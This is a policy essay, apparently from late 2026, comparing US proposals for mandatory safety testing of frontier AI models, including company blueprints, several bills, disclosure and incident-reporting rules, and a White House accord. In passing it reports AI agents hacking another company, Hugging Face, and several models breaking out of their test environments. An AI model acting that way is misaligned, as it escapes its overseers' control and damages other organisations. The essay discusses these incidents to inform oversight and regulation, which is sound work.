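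OpenAI's language was stronger by September, after its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He still pointed Congress to the June blueprint and didn't propose letting any agency block a model. But he wrote that the company expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar, even if it would have designed them differently, so OpenAI might accept a bill that gave an agency that power.

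The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the companies should have to wait until Congress has set up licensing and independent testing. It says company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested on the assumption that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which isn't true of a catastrophe.

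### The case for keeping testing voluntary

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of compulsory testing. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he also said existing laws gave the government adequate tools. The recall of Fable 5 partly supports that claim, because officials stopped an American model without a new law, though the export rules they used fitted the problem poorly.

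A voluntary system is also easier for companies to accept. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's executive order in June. But Anthropic asked for much stricter rules eight days later.

Amodei gives a better argument for waiting, though he no longer accepts it. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law passed then might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He believes Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, removed that uncertainty for hacking.

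The old argument still partly applies to the other dangers. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. If Congress required tests for these now, CAISI or the evaluators would have to invent the tests while using them to judge models. Congress could instead start with cyber capability, where testers have more experience, and add other dangers as the methods improve.

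Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, doubts that voluntary safeguards can survive competition. He told a conference in October that the industry had "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that holds back a risky model could lose customers to one that doesn't, so developers may release risky models even if they would all prefer to be careful. Developers don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it already had a leading model on sale.

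### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would run the tests. Developers would be banned from releasing an advanced model without taking part, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they did. A developer that took part could still release a model that performed terribly, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules.

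The 2026 bills go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

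*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of that bill with two newer ones, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | What could follow an adverse result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | No automatic block; fines for not taking part | Introduced in September 2025; not passed |
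| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | Suspension or restriction for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July 2026; since revised by Trahan |
| Senate negotiations | Government auditors | The government could try to block the model, with federal courts involved | Still under negotiation in mid-September 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No approval, so no release | Introduced by Schiff by early December 2026 |
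| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block release | Discussion draft in early December 2026 |

These proposals differ most when a test is late or its result is unclear. Suppose an agency has found signs of a dangerous ability but needs another month to be sure. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval before releasing the model. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release it once the deadline passed. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to decide whether the incomplete evidence amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing makes the developer bear the delay, so it leaves less of the risk with the public than the other two approaches do.

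Licensing is also the easiest system for an overworked or hostile agency to abuse, because the agency can block a model by doing nothing. Hashim and colleagues suggest one reply, that the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. A formal system could at least give companies a law to cite, though the bill's deadlines and appeals would matter more than whether the system is called licensing.

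The SAFE AI Act would have government staff test models before a company used them, even internally. This would cover the period when several models have broken out of their test environments. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, support the draft, the only one of the three proposals with formal backing from both parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the draft's main drawback is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

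In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Business Standard reports, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that they were considering a "duty of care". Under this duty, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Nobody outside the talks knew what would count as reasonable. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles in October. They look to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

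Other legislators want rules that don't depend on test results. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems. That would make recalls easier, except for open-weight models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban "superintelligence" permanently, regardless of test results.

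None of these proposals had become law by early December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By 4 December he and Trahan were still talking, but he had not formally joined the revised bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trump has also suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

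### Who would publish the results

Under both companies' plans, the developer would publish the test results. OpenAI's version would require developers to disclose CAISI's findings and their own responses, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Khan objects that the developer would write the report and also choose what to leave out. OpenAI's proposed yearly audit wouldn't catch omissions, because it would check only whether the company had followed its own safety framework. Khan wants developers to file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and she wants someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions.

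Under Anthropic's plan, a developer would publish a system card with each major model and a risk report at least every six months. Readers should be able to "reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main claims. A public review would make it harder to hide omissions like those of drug companies, which left most of the FDA's criticisms out of their press releases. The evaluator would still have to protect confidential information, so it might call a redaction misleading without being able to explain why.

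Anthropic wants developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, but would exempt the reports from public records laws. Its definition covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some kinds of deception by a model. It might not cover a model hacking another company during a test without causing serious damage. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to notify any organisation whose security a model had bypassed and whose protected systems or data it had accessed or damaged, so the victim of such a hack would be told.

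The original FRONTIER Act would also require developers to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. But a new federal law could reduce publication if it replaced state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. OpenAI wants a national law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones worked. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

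### Who would check the government's test

Most of these proposals concern how the government should check developers, but the Federation of American Scientists also wants the government's testing checked. Its proposal of 9 October 2026 would keep the NSA's cyber benchmark classified while bringing in assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These nonprofits, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for government agencies.

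A research centre would assess each model against the NSA's standard, and federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The NSA would have to go against the centre's findings to favour one company over an equally capable rival. The process would no longer depend on one official being right, though the public still wouldn't see the tasks or the scores.

An extra assessor costs money and takes time, and the government has a developer's model for only 30 days. The Federation replies that these centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't need money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and a centre that worked closely with the agency might hesitate to tell it that a test was badly designed. Letting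 the assessors report disagreements directly to Congress would make them more independent.

Khan, who commented on OpenAI's plan, thinks government employees could do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors, because there are only about five frontier developers. Government employees wouldn't rely on developers for fees, but using them wouldn't reassure outsiders who distrust the government. Khan also worries about who designs the tests, because OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it will be measuring. CAISI probably can't avoid using some of their expertise, so she wants the methods published, independently validated and ultimately written by CAISI.

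The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that can get early access to a covered model. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a power company or a hospital could see whether it might qualify. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests for hacking ability. It would also make favouritism easier to detect, although outsiders would need to know which organisations had got access to check whether officials had followed the criteria.

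### The White House accord

The administration's alternative to legislation is the accord it signed with six companies on 29 September 2026. Common Dreams gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. Trump has called it "morally binding". On 3 December his AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and set the first dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

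- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

The controls are meant to check that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which addresses the summer's break-ins. The companies are supposed to act within weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after Congress passed it.

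But the milestones only set dates for when people start work. They don't include publishing the auditors' findings or giving them to CAISI, and they don't specify what a company must do if its auditor finds that a model is unsafe. They also don't connect the auditors' work to the government's tests. An auditor could approve a model that the NSA had placed above its threshold, or criticise one that CAISI had found safe, without either agency learning of the disagreement. The companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, so Anthropic's worry about shopping for lenient evaluators also applies.

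In his October remarks, Schiff said he didn't think "the self-policing moral authority argument is sufficient". He had already argued for putting independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called that one of the most promising suggestions, but said it needed a law to apply to every company. The accord can't do that, since it doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it.

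### What polls can show

Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for their publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll measures opinion on the pace of AI and is little guide to views on testing. People who want a slowdown could still distrust the government to decide which models are safe, and opponents could want every test result published.

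The wording of a poll question about testing could easily determine the answer. A pollster asking about the SAFE AI Act could ask whether companies should have to test their models for safety before release, and agreeing would seem to have no downside. The pollster could also ask whether the commerce secretary should be able to ban an AI product, and many people would answer partly according to what they think of the president. Support would fall if the question mentioned that testing might delay a useful medical tool, and rise if it mentioned that a model had helped to plan an attack.

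Surveys of experts have a similar problem with the word "mandatory". OpenAI's June blueprint, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the MONITOR Act all make testing mandatory, but only the MONITOR Act requires developers to get approval before release. An expert who supports "mandatory testing" could have any of them in mind. A more useful survey would ask separately who should see the results, who should be able to stop a release, and what should happen if the test isn't finished on time.
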